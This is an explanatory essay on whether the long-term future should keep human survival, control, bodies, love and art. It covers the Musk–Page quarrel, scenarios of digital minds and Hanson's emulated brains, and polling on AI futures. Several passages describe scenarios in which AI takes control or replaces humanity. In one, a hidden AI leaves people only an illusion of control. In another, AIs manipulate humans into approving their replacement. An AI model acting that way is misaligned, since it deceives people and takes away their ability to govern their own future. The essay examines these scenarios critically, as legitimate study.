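# Human-Centred Futures: Whether People Want the Future to Keep Bodies, Love and Poetry

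## What is a human-centred future?

A human-centred future is a long-term future that keeps something of humanity. The phrase covers several hopes. One person may want human beings to go on existing, another may want them to stay in charge, and a third may care most about keeping bodies, families and poems. Someone else may be content as long as whoever comes later cares about the things humans care about. People who argue about the far future often fail to distinguish these hopes, as in a well-known quarrel between two technology billionaires.

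In July 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, held a birthday party in the Napa Valley, and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, was a guest. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Page predicted that humans would merge with artificially intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled speciesist), meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

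Accounts of the evening differ. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, while Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, dates the party to 2013 and reports that Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable as the human kind. Musk gave the starkest version in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*).

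None of these versions is Page's own, and one later recollection fits the last of them badly. In Semana's *Elon Musk reaccionó a una predicción de Larry Page sobre el futuro* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, says Page told him in 2015 that by the end of the century Page would be exploring the galaxies at the head of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself. Planning to lead the expedition in person does not obviously fit with hoping to be replaced.

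Musk and Page may have wanted the same future and disagreed only about the odds, since Musk expected the machines to kill everyone and Page didn't. But they probably disagreed about value as well. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that some people in Silicon Valley think all consciousness, digital or biological, deserves equal treatment, and that he disagrees, as O'Neill recounts in *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it*. However, Musk does not defend the human body as it stands. His company Neuralink makes brain implants, and its stated goal is "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

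In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he could side with either man, depending on what the AIs turned out to be like, though he had at first thought their difference in values was unbridgeable. He leaned towards Page if the AIs had recognisable hopes and made art of their own, and sided with Musk if they were unconscious machinery turning the galaxy into paperclips.

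### Four things a future can keep

A future is human-centred if it keeps at least one of four things, and separating them clears up much of the confusion. *Human survival* means that members of *Homo sapiens* go on existing. *Human control* means that human beings make the main collective decisions. The *human way of life* is the set of familiar features of living: having a body, being born and growing up, love, family, art and poetry. *Human values* are what human beings care about, and they could guide a future whether or not humans live in it. Because this definition is so broad, the first thing to ask anybody who says they want a human future is which of the four they mean.

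Humanity could survive without controlling its future. In the Protector God scenario from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, an all-but-omnipotent AI looks after human happiness, intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in that world might marry, write and vote much as they do now. They would keep most of the human way of life, but their control would be an illusion. Isaacson quotes Musk, describing his hopes for his own AI company, as saying that an AI bent on understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, because humans are an interesting part of it. He may be right, but the AI would then be the one deciding whether to preserve humanity.

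Human control of AI doesn't guarantee that human values survive. In the scenario called Enslaved God, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who controls it. If that person were a dictator, a human would still be in control, but most of what other people care about could disappear.

Huxley's (1932) novel *Brave New World* is the classic example of keeping human bodies while losing the human way of life. Its World State grows citizens in bottles, sorts them into castes, and keeps them content with conditioning, casual sex and a drug called soma. The citizens are *Homo sapiens*, and so are the Controllers who govern them. But nobody has a mother, lasting love is considered indecent, and Shakespeare is forbidden. In chapter 17, the Savage, an outsider who has read Shakespeare, tells one of the Controllers, "Art,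 science—you seem to have paid a fairly high price for your happiness." The Controller agrees and adds that religion was given up too.

An *upload* is a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. If everyone uploaded and the last biological person died, humanity would not have survived in the sense above. But the uploads might still fall in love and quarrel about poems, which Huxley's citizens no longer do, even though they are biologically human. The human way of life evidently has several parts, and a future can keep some of them without the others.

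The uploads might not be the people whose brains they copy, or anyone at all. Most transhumanists think they could be those people, according to Max More's opening essay in More and Vita-More (2013), *The Transhumanist Reader*. They hold some form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as a belief consists in its causal role: what brings it about, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this theory, any physical material can support a mind if it plays the right roles. More gives the example of a brain whose neurons are gradually replaced by synthetic parts that do the same job, perhaps with the same mind and personality persisting throughout. A reader who rejects functionalism may think the uploads are only very good recordings of people.

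Human values can also outlast human survival and control. In the scenario called Descendants, AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit, and humans come to see the AIs much as proud parents see a cleverer child who learns from them and then achieves what they only dreamed of. Human values survive in this scenario if the AIs really did learn what mattered to humans.

### Five futures

Three more terms describe who might live in the future. A *posthuman* is a being of human origin whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term more exactly, as a being that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain in at least one "general central capacity". He lists three such capacities, which are healthspan (how long one stays fully healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Someone who stayed healthy and active for five hundred years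 but otherwise lived an ordinary human life would therefore qualify. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer, either an upload or one that engineers built from scratch. A *successor* is a being or civilisation that takes over humanity's place in shaping the future.

Most visions of the long-term future come close to one of five types. In the first, continued human life, people with roughly today's bodies and abilities go on living in familiar ways and running their own affairs. In the second, people have enhanced themselves with drugs, genetic changes or implants, perhaps enough to become posthuman. In the third, people have been uploaded and are no longer biological. In the fourth, biological humans live beside digital minds, and in the fifth, artificial successors live without humans.

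| Future | Human survival | Human control | Human way of life | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued human life | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Uncertain: people can rule badly |
| Enhanced humans | Uncertain: with enough changes they may be a new species | Keeps, if the enhanced still count as human | Uncertain: bodies stay, ageing and ordinary birth may go | Uncertain: altered minds may want other things |
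| Uploaded humans | Loses, if everyone uploads | Uncertain: is an upload a human being? | Loses bodies and birth, may keep love and art | Uncertain: copies start with them and may drift |
| Humans beside digital minds | Keeps | Uncertain: depends on who holds power | Keeps, at least for the humans | Uncertain: depends on who holds power |
| Artificial successors alone | Loses | Loses | Loses bodies and birth, the rest uncertain | Uncertain: depends on what the successors care about |

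The last column has the same answer in every row, for different reasons. Choosing who lives in the future doesn't settle what they will live for. *Brave New World* doesn't fit neatly into any row, because its people are human but the State has engineered many of them to be less capable.

The table also helps place the Napa quarrel. In Musk's testimony, Page is happy with the bottom row, but Page's talk of merging with machines and riding a probe across the galaxy fits the second or third. The critic Émile Torres thinks this difference deserves more attention than it gets. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves from people who would build wholly new AIs that displace us. Torres opposes both, and also separates a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans remain after posthumans arrive,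 from a "replacement view", in which ordinary humans do not.

### The moral vocabulary

A being has *moral status* if its interests ought to count for its own sake. For example, a child has moral status but a chair doesn't. People disagree about whether any digital mind could have it, and much else depends on the answer.

*Speciesism* is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom O'Neill quotes, calls it a prejudice, which makes it wrong by definition. The definition here leaves open whether it is wrong. *Substrate bias* is giving a mind less weight because it is made of something other than living tissue. By Tegmark's account, this was Page's real complaint, since he accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior merely because they were silicon-based rather than carbon-based. The two biases don't always go together. Someone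 who would welcome intelligent aliens of flesh and blood but is indifferent to the deletion of an uploaded human has a substrate bias but isn't clearly speciesist.

The *impartial view* is that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermism alone doesn't specify who should live in that future, and "humanity" in longtermist writing can include more than human beings. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, a hostile source, notes that Bostrom has written of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that could include sentient AI.

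Humanism puts human beings and their flourishing at the centre, and More describes it as tending to rely on education and culture alone to improve human nature. Transhumanism shares this optimism about improvement but would also use technology. For a transhumanist, More writes, human nature is "just one point along an evolutionary pathway" and we owe it no allegiance. Transhumanists usually emphasise choice. According to *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), they think individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements to use, whereas "bioconservatives" generally oppose using technology to modify human nature.

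Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial successors to replace humanity. Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Many people who would gladly upload themselves are appalled at the idea of making way for a machine with no human past, so the three views are not mild, medium and strong versions of the same position.

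### What people prefer and what would be best

Finding out which of these futures people prefer doesn't settle which would be best. Huxley's World State would win any poll of its own citizens, but the Savage rejects it. "I want God, I want poetry, I want real danger," he tells the Controller, Mustapha Mond. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and the Savage agrees. Earlier in the conversation, they disagree about what the citizens' contentment proves. Mond holds that a happy citizen is perfect by the standards of that society, and that nobody can judge that society by the rules of the old world. The Savage argues that worth doesn't depend on what anyone happens to want.

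Mond's position has a weakness whether or not the Savage is right about God and danger. The State conditioned its citizens to like their lives, so their liking them is poor evidence that the lives are good. Descendants has the same problem. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the AIs replace humans while "making us view them as our worthy descendants", and approval that the AIs arranged for themselves shouldn't count for much.

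People can also turn down something good. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that humans may be as badly placed to imagine posthuman life as chimpanzees are to understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and friendships. Someone who rejects a posthuman life might see a real loss in it, or might be showing *status quo bias*, preferring a state of affairs because it is the present one. A "no" on a questionnaire, without an explanation, doesn't show which is the case.

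Still, preferences may matter even when they are mistaken, because the people who hold them would have to live through the change or die in it. Alexander imagines an alien fleet, more advanced than we are and presumably just as conscious, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He thinks humans should fight it off if they can, and that even Page would agree. He writes that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs if they didn't want to do it by force.

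## How would a future built around other kinds of mind differ from a human one?

A few biological facts partly shape human life. Each person has one body, starts as a baby, dies within about a century and cannot be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many of our moral intuitions and practices rest on facts like these. Such facts might not apply to digital minds. Enhanced humans would still have bodies and parents, so the lives of digital minds would differ most from ours.

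### Bodies and sensation

People have to keep a body alive, and their feelings evolved to help them do it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this may be why pain can be so much more intense than pleasure. A few moments in a fire can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances nearly as much. Evolution has also limited pleasure, so people enjoy food mainly when they are hungry and grow bored of most other pleasures.

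A digital mind has no stomach or skin. It might still have a robot body, or a simulated one in a virtual world, but its designers could choose what it felt. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human suffering, and perhaps minds capable of bliss or misery more intense than a human brain can produce.

Digital minds might feel nothing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a civilisation of digital minds could hold concerts and weddings that nobody enjoyed.

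### Birth, childhood and copying

A new human needs nine months in the womb and about twenty years of upbringing, and turns out different from everyone who came before. A new digital mind could be copied from an existing one in the time it takes to copy a file. The copy would begin as an adult with all the original's skills and memories, and the two would diverge from then on.

Suppose a mind copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. After ten days there are 1,024 minds, and after twenty about a million. After 33 days there are about 8.6 billion, more than the roughly 8.3 billion humans now alive. A human population that doubled every 25 years, which is very fast, would need 825 years to grow by the same factor.

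But the copies need hardware. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) includes a suggested working assumption that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, put at 10^15 operations a second. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do roughly that. So the copies would need 8.6 billion such chips on the thirty-third day and another 8.6 billion on the thirty-fourth. Chip factories would soon be unable to keep up with daily doubling, but even a population that doubled only every three weeks would pass the human one in under two years.

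The economist Robin Hanson has thought longer than most about what copying would do to wages. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, which he calls ems, short for emulations. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a given job would fall to the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + incentive

The incentive here is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Suppose training a lawyer costs $500,000. A single human lawyer has to earn all of that back, but a million copies of a trained em would each have to earn back only 50 cents. The wage then comes close to the rent on a computer, which Hanson expects to be far less than a human needs to live on. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion and add that the wage may also be too low for older, obsolete digital minds. Anyone who lived by working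 would need some other income. Hanson agrees that minimum-wage laws could hold pay up. He thinks strong global coordination to regulate copying could also prevent the fall, but would require a great deal of surveillance.

Copying would cause problems for voting sooner. In a country with 50 million human voters, the copies of one mind would be a majority by day 26, when there would be 67 million of them, and they would start out with identical political opinions. Making each copy wait eighteen years for the vote would only postpone this. Hanson concludes that "one em one vote" works badly and that weighting votes by speed, so that a mind running twice as fast gets twice the votes, might do better, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, an em that split its budget between two half-speed copies would gain no votes.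 But anyone who could afford more hardware could buy more votes.

The idea of a family also changes. Identical twins share their genes but have separate memories, while two copies share everything up to the moment of copying. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a *clan*, and expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families. Marriage is harder, because if a married woman copies herself, two women remember marrying the same man. In Hanson's society whole teams are usually copied together, so perhaps her husband could be copied too.

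### Separate minds and shared ones

Each person has a separate brain and can share thoughts only through speech, writing or facial expressions, which are slow and allow lying. This separation makes it nearly always clear how many people are in a room, and which of them made a promise or committed a crime.

Unlike human minds, digital minds would not be enclosed in separate skulls. Hanson suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching parts of their emulated brains into matching states. Close teams might do this routinely while hiding their thoughts from outsiders.

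Counting minds would then become difficult. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller describes one AI model on one cluster of chips that holds the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. This could count as one mind or a hundred. Shiller counts from the user's side, which gives a hundred. Caviola and Saad struggled to find a suitable criterion to give the people they surveyed and left the matter open. Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether even an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

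Much of the law depends on whether a copy of a mind counts as the same person as the original. If a mind commits fraud and then copies itself, both remember doing it, and it is not clear that punishing only the original would be fair. Hanson would make the whole clan of copies liable, which would strike most people today as collective punishment.

### Lifespan and memory

Human bodies wear out, and nobody can keep a backup. Death is therefore certain, happens once and can't be reversed. Hanson's ems can save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so an accident need erase only a few minutes of their experience. But their minds still age, becoming inflexible as they adapt to one set of conditions. After a few subjective centuries they can't compete with younger ems and have to retire.

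Digital lives could also be much shorter than ours. Someone who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, and Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this very common. There might then be huge numbers of minds that are psychologically adult but only days old, and that are unlikely to live long even though they could.

Calendar time would be a poor guide to how much a digital mind had experienced. Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human could live through a thousand years of its own experience in one calendar year.

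Memory would be easier to alter too. A mind that restored a copy of itself from last week would forget the past week, including whatever it had learned and anyone it had met. Apologies and forgiveness make sense partly because people now have to live with what they have done. A mind that could restore an earlier version of itself after a quarrel might not bother to make up.

### Work and leisure

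Most humans must work to eat, and they must stop when they get tired. For minds that needed neither food nor rest, leisure could expand enormously or disappear.

According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers a future in which technology does everything of economic value at almost no cost, and a more radical one in which AI is better than people even at raising children.

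Leisure disappears if the minds that matter economically never need a break. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that humans, or at least biological ones, will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers in the long run. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he is unimpressed by the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, since it assumes that humans will still have money to pay them. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children supply the values, while the guard does the work. Similarly, AIs might still work for what people care about even if people can't compete for any job.

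### Love, art and play

Human reproduction needs two parents, and children are helpless for years and usually need more than one adult. Sexual desire, lasting couples and parental love plausibly owe something to these needs. Minds that reproduce by copying would have no such needs. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of things such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that digital minds might combine these more efficiently and have more and deeper friendships than we do. Whether the result would still count as friendship belongs to the later question of what a good future has to keep.

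Art and play are harder to explain, since they seem to use time and energy for no practical return. One common theory is that they work partly as signals. Being funny or dancing well is hard to fake, so it shows potential mates and allies that a person is clever and healthy and has energy to spare. Minds that could let others inspect their abilities directly would have less use for such displays.

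### Bostrom's argument about evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that if competition continues unchecked, it could eliminate love, play and art. He calls minds that keep such things "eudaemonic" agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans take pleasure in love, jokes, games and art because the underlying dispositions helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
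2. Conditions change, and there is no guarantee that these dispositions will go on being useful.
3. Once minds run on computers, people can copy and alter them, so new variants will appear quickly. Some of these will do nothing but work.
4. If those variants produce more with the same resources and spend the surplus on more copies, they will multiply faster.
5. Eudaemonic agents will then make up an ever smaller part of the population, even if nobody wanted this to happen.

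In a bleaker version, minds gradually replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the same job better, until no conscious being remains. Bostrom imagines a society with technology far beyond ours but nobody whose welfare matters.

An invented example shows how fast step 4 could work. Take equal populations of two kinds of mind. The pure workers reinvest everything and double in each period. The eudaemonic minds spend a quarter of their surplus on enjoying themselves, so they grow by only 75%. After 33 periods the eudaemonic minds have gone from half of the total to about 1.2%, though their population has grown about a hundred million times larger. Falling behind does them no harm while there is room for everyone to grow. They are in danger once hardware or energy runs short and they have to bid for it against rivals who outnumber them eighty to one.

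The argument depends on several assumptions. Minds must be easy enough to alter that someone can remove an engineer's love of music and still have a good engineer. The altered minds must pass the change on to their copies. Competition must be fierce enough that a small difference in efficiency decides who survives, and nobody can be able to stop it. Most importantly, play and affection must reduce efficiency overall. They often don't in humans, because rest restores concentration and people work better with colleagues they like. A digital worker might not need the rest, since its employer could start every shift with a copy saved when it was fresh.

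Bostrom's remedy is global coordination. He thinks that under some conditions the only way out would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. It could change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing minds that only work, subsidising the eudaemonic ones, or limiting copying. It would have to act before the pure workers became too powerful to control, and it could have no serious external rival. Protecting activities such as dancing in this way would concentrate a lot of power, and a bad singleton could be worse than the original problem.

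An easier solution may be for agents with good values to copy whatever their ruthless competitors do and differ only in how they finally use what they gain. A eudaemonic mind could work nonstop for a century and then write poetry. Carlsmith discusses the assumption that such agents can do this, called the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If it holds, good values are not an inherent handicap.

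But it might not hold. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't do the same without destroying what they wanted to use. Negotiation wouldn't help much, because this is what the locusts want. Good agents may also refuse to lie or steal, or have fragile humans to protect, which would put them at a disadvantage in a fight. Carlsmith doesn't claim that locusts are likely, and how much damage they could do depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space, which nobody knows.

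The workers might be happy all the same. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against projecting our own feelings onto an emulated worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but a mind selected for the job might love it.

### The Age of Em

Hanson's book is the most detailed attempt to describe such a society. He assumes that emulating a brain becomes cheap, perhaps within a century, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard economics, physics and social science to one area of life after another.

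In Hanson's scenario, nearly all ems (emulated human brains) are copies of a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, and each clan of copies may have billions or even trillions of members (Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* has a good account). The typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so a physical body has to be about a millimetre tall to feel natural to control. Most ems live in a few hot, crowded cities and spend their days in virtual offices. The economy doubles every few weeks, and Hanson roughly guesses that the whole era lasts a year or two, which for a typical em would be one or two thousand years.

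| Human trait | What happens to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Having a body | Mostly virtual, good-looking, free of hunger and sickness | Ems live and work in virtual reality |
| Childhood | Rare | It is cheaper to raise and train one em and copy it |
| Leisure | Kept, but scarce, with working days of perhaps 12 hours | Wages are close to the cost of hardware |
| Sex and romance | Probably kept, though some ems may suppress their sex drive | The desires are human, but reproduction no longer needs them |
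| Art and parenting | Weaker inclinations, without complete loss | Brains are too complex to redesign |
| Religion and ritual | Stronger than today | Poorer societies tend towards the values of farming peoples |
| A single continuous life | Dropped for most copies | Short-lived copies do most tasks more cheaply |

Hanson calls the short-lived copies *spurs*. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur finishes its task by the end of the day, then either retires or ends. He thinks ems would see this as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, much as we might see an evening when we drank too much, rather than as death. This attitude is one of the least familiar in the book, and much depends on it because spurs do most of the work.

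In Hanson's future, biological humans survive at the margins of society and lose most of their control over it. They can't earn wages, but those who own assets get rich quickly, and Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. A surprising amount of the human way of life continues, though mainly among beings who are not biologically human.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how much of that way of life competition would remove, mainly because they make different assumptions about editing minds. Bostrom's pure workers are possible only if someone can remove parts of a mind. Hanson's ems come from human brains that nobody understands well enough to reorganise, so selection can only act on more or less ordinary people.

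Selection alone might be enough, however. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he says, roughly the opposite of most of Hanson's detailed predictions would happen. Hanson expects ems to be unusually likely to be married, religious and agreeable, because productive people today tend to be. But that correlation comes from workers who go home in the evening. A happy marriage may help them recover from work without helping a spur that exists for an hour. Caplan's argument seems stronger, at least for the jobs that spurs do.

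Hanson's predictions about timing look weaker than his predictions about em society. He assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities. Since then, AI built by machine learning has advanced very quickly, and nobody has emulated a human brain. This matters because ems would inherit love and humour from the people they copy, while an AI built from scratch would not. Shiller notes, however, that AI systems have taken on person-like forms after training on human data, and that this may remain the best way to make digital minds.

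### Whether and when digital minds will exist

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one.

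| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Respondents thought that brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience at all, but that machine-learning systems would probably be the first to have it. The survey asked them to assume that the first digital mind was created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would then take to match various numbers of humans in total capacity for welfare. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, so the mean for a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Respondents pointed out that the 2040 assumption also shortens the estimates, because a world that builds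 one digital mind by then is probably a world where building them is easy.

These figures are probably too high. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were more likely to be in the sample, and the differences between groups support this. For 2040, the median was about 50% among the digital-minds researchers and 15% among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. In *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola told PRISM that his own estimates are slightly below the survey's medians.

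A larger survey with a more representative sample of AI researchers gives similar long-run numbers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The figures for the American public were 5%, 30% and 60%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a more recent survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infant consciousness, in which respondents were asked which groups have some conscious members. Only 6% selected current AI systems, while 39% selected future ones.

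The wording of the question seems to matter a lot. Caviola reports in Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* that when he and a colleague asked 1,202 Americans whether future AI could ever be conscious, 45% said it was impossible and only 23% said it was possible. That is hard to reconcile with the public's median estimate of a 60% chance of conscious AI by 2100. People who have to enter a percentage may be giving a number to something they would call impossible if offered that option.

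Instead of relying on consciousness, Shiller's newer forecast counts AI systems by five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and a system's "mindedness" is its squared total divided by 225, so the maximum total of 15 gives 1. A virtual friend that scores 3 on four traits and 2 on the fifth gets 14² ÷ 225, or 0.87.

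On this definition there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although Shiller's 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. In the median case, most of them are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Caviola and Saad's respondents, by contrast, gave a median estimate that only 10% of digital minds would be designed for social interaction with humans. Shiller doubts that computing power will limit the number, which is more likely to depend on how comfortable people are with machines that behave like persons. If people dislike the idea, companies may make their AIs blander and more obviously mechanical.

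## Do people want the future to resemble present human life?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want humans to stay in charge and keep working. Pollsters rarely ask them whether they would mind if artificial successors eventually replaced everyone, so their views on that are much harder to find out.

The most direct evidence comes from an American polling firm, Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 people about futures that AI developers describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the sample was representative of American adults and gives these results:

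| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. For comparison, Teslo mentions that 23% of Americans wanted their country to take over Greenland.

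Teslo interprets the answers as a rejection of even a future in which AI goes well. A life without work appeals to people less once they picture it in detail and notice how much bargaining power they would lose. Ordinary people have some leverage over those who govern them because somebody has to run the power plants and sit on juries. They would have much less if machines did everything. Researchers call this slow loss of influence "gradual disempowerment", and Teslo thinks most people sense the danger without knowing the term.

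This may be true of many respondents, but it assumes they believed that the AI in the question would be benign, and many probably didn't. Earlier in 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reported that 69% of respondents expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people, while 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. It also reported that 56% distrusted leaders who say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone. Someone with these beliefs who is asked about a world run by superintelligent AI will imagine a bad world, even if the pollster had a good one in mind. It is easy to mistake doubt that a future would turn out as promised for dislike of that future, as in the quarrel between Musk and Page.

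The answers about stopping AI are also hard to reconcile. More people would push the button (58%) than want superintelligent agents never to exist (45%), so some of them may want a delay but not object to superintelligence later. Other polls also suggest a preference for delay. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, in which 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Many people who would push a button to stop AI would probably have chosen to slow it down if they had been given that option.

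### Can Blue Rose's polling be trusted?

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the technology-policy institute ITIF attacked Blue Rose's earlier AI report as a Democratic Party messaging document. ITIF's main complaints were that the pollsters offered false choices, used emotive language before measuring opinion, emphasised the most alarming numbers, and tested a political advertisement containing an invented statistic.

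Some of ITIF's criticism is right. Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount" tech companies can profit, or should give those companies incentives even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Unsurprisingly, 58% chose the workers and 20% chose the companies. People who think AI will make both workers and companies richer had no good answer. The advertisement claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. The report ends with a chart of how much such videos increase support for Democrats.

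Two of ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It objects that Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite", but that question was in a December 2025 survey, and the AI questions come from separate surveys in January and March. ITIF also says the report buries its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic. That finding is on the same slide as the alarming 69%, under a heading stating that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI".

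Only some of this carries over to the November survey. None of the results that Teslo reports tests a party's message, and the question about a world without work concerns a kind of society, not a choice between workers and companies. But the firm still has the same political interests, and a pollster can slant a description of a future without offering a false choice. Respondents might have answered very differently if the pollster had first told them that everyone in the world without work would be rich.

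ITIF also dismisses superintelligence as a "science-fiction hypothetical". That objection applies to the new survey and to every other poll about the far future, because people can only be asked about it hypothetically. Still, it is a reason to treat the answers as first reactions, which the wording can easily shift. When Blue Rose asked people how they felt about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic. When it asked about AI's "long-term impact" on society as a whole, only 18% were optimistic, while 39% were pessimistic and 29% unsure. If two such similar questions can differ by 26 points, nobody should give much weight to the difference between 59% and 68%.

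The best way to check a partisan pollster's results is to compare them with other pollsters' results. On control and legal rights, pollsters with different sponsors have found majorities at least as large.

### Work

In an earlier survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that young people and non-voters liked the idea most, but fewer than 30% of either group thought it would be a good thing. Most respondents believed that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

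Money seems to have been only part of what worried voters. A plurality thought every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, so they clearly cared who gets the proceeds. But when Blue Rose offered two ways of supporting people who had lost their work, more chose guaranteed jobs than a universal basic income, even though a basic income would meet the need for money just as well and leave them with more free time. Consistent Democrats leaned more towards the basic income than other voters did.

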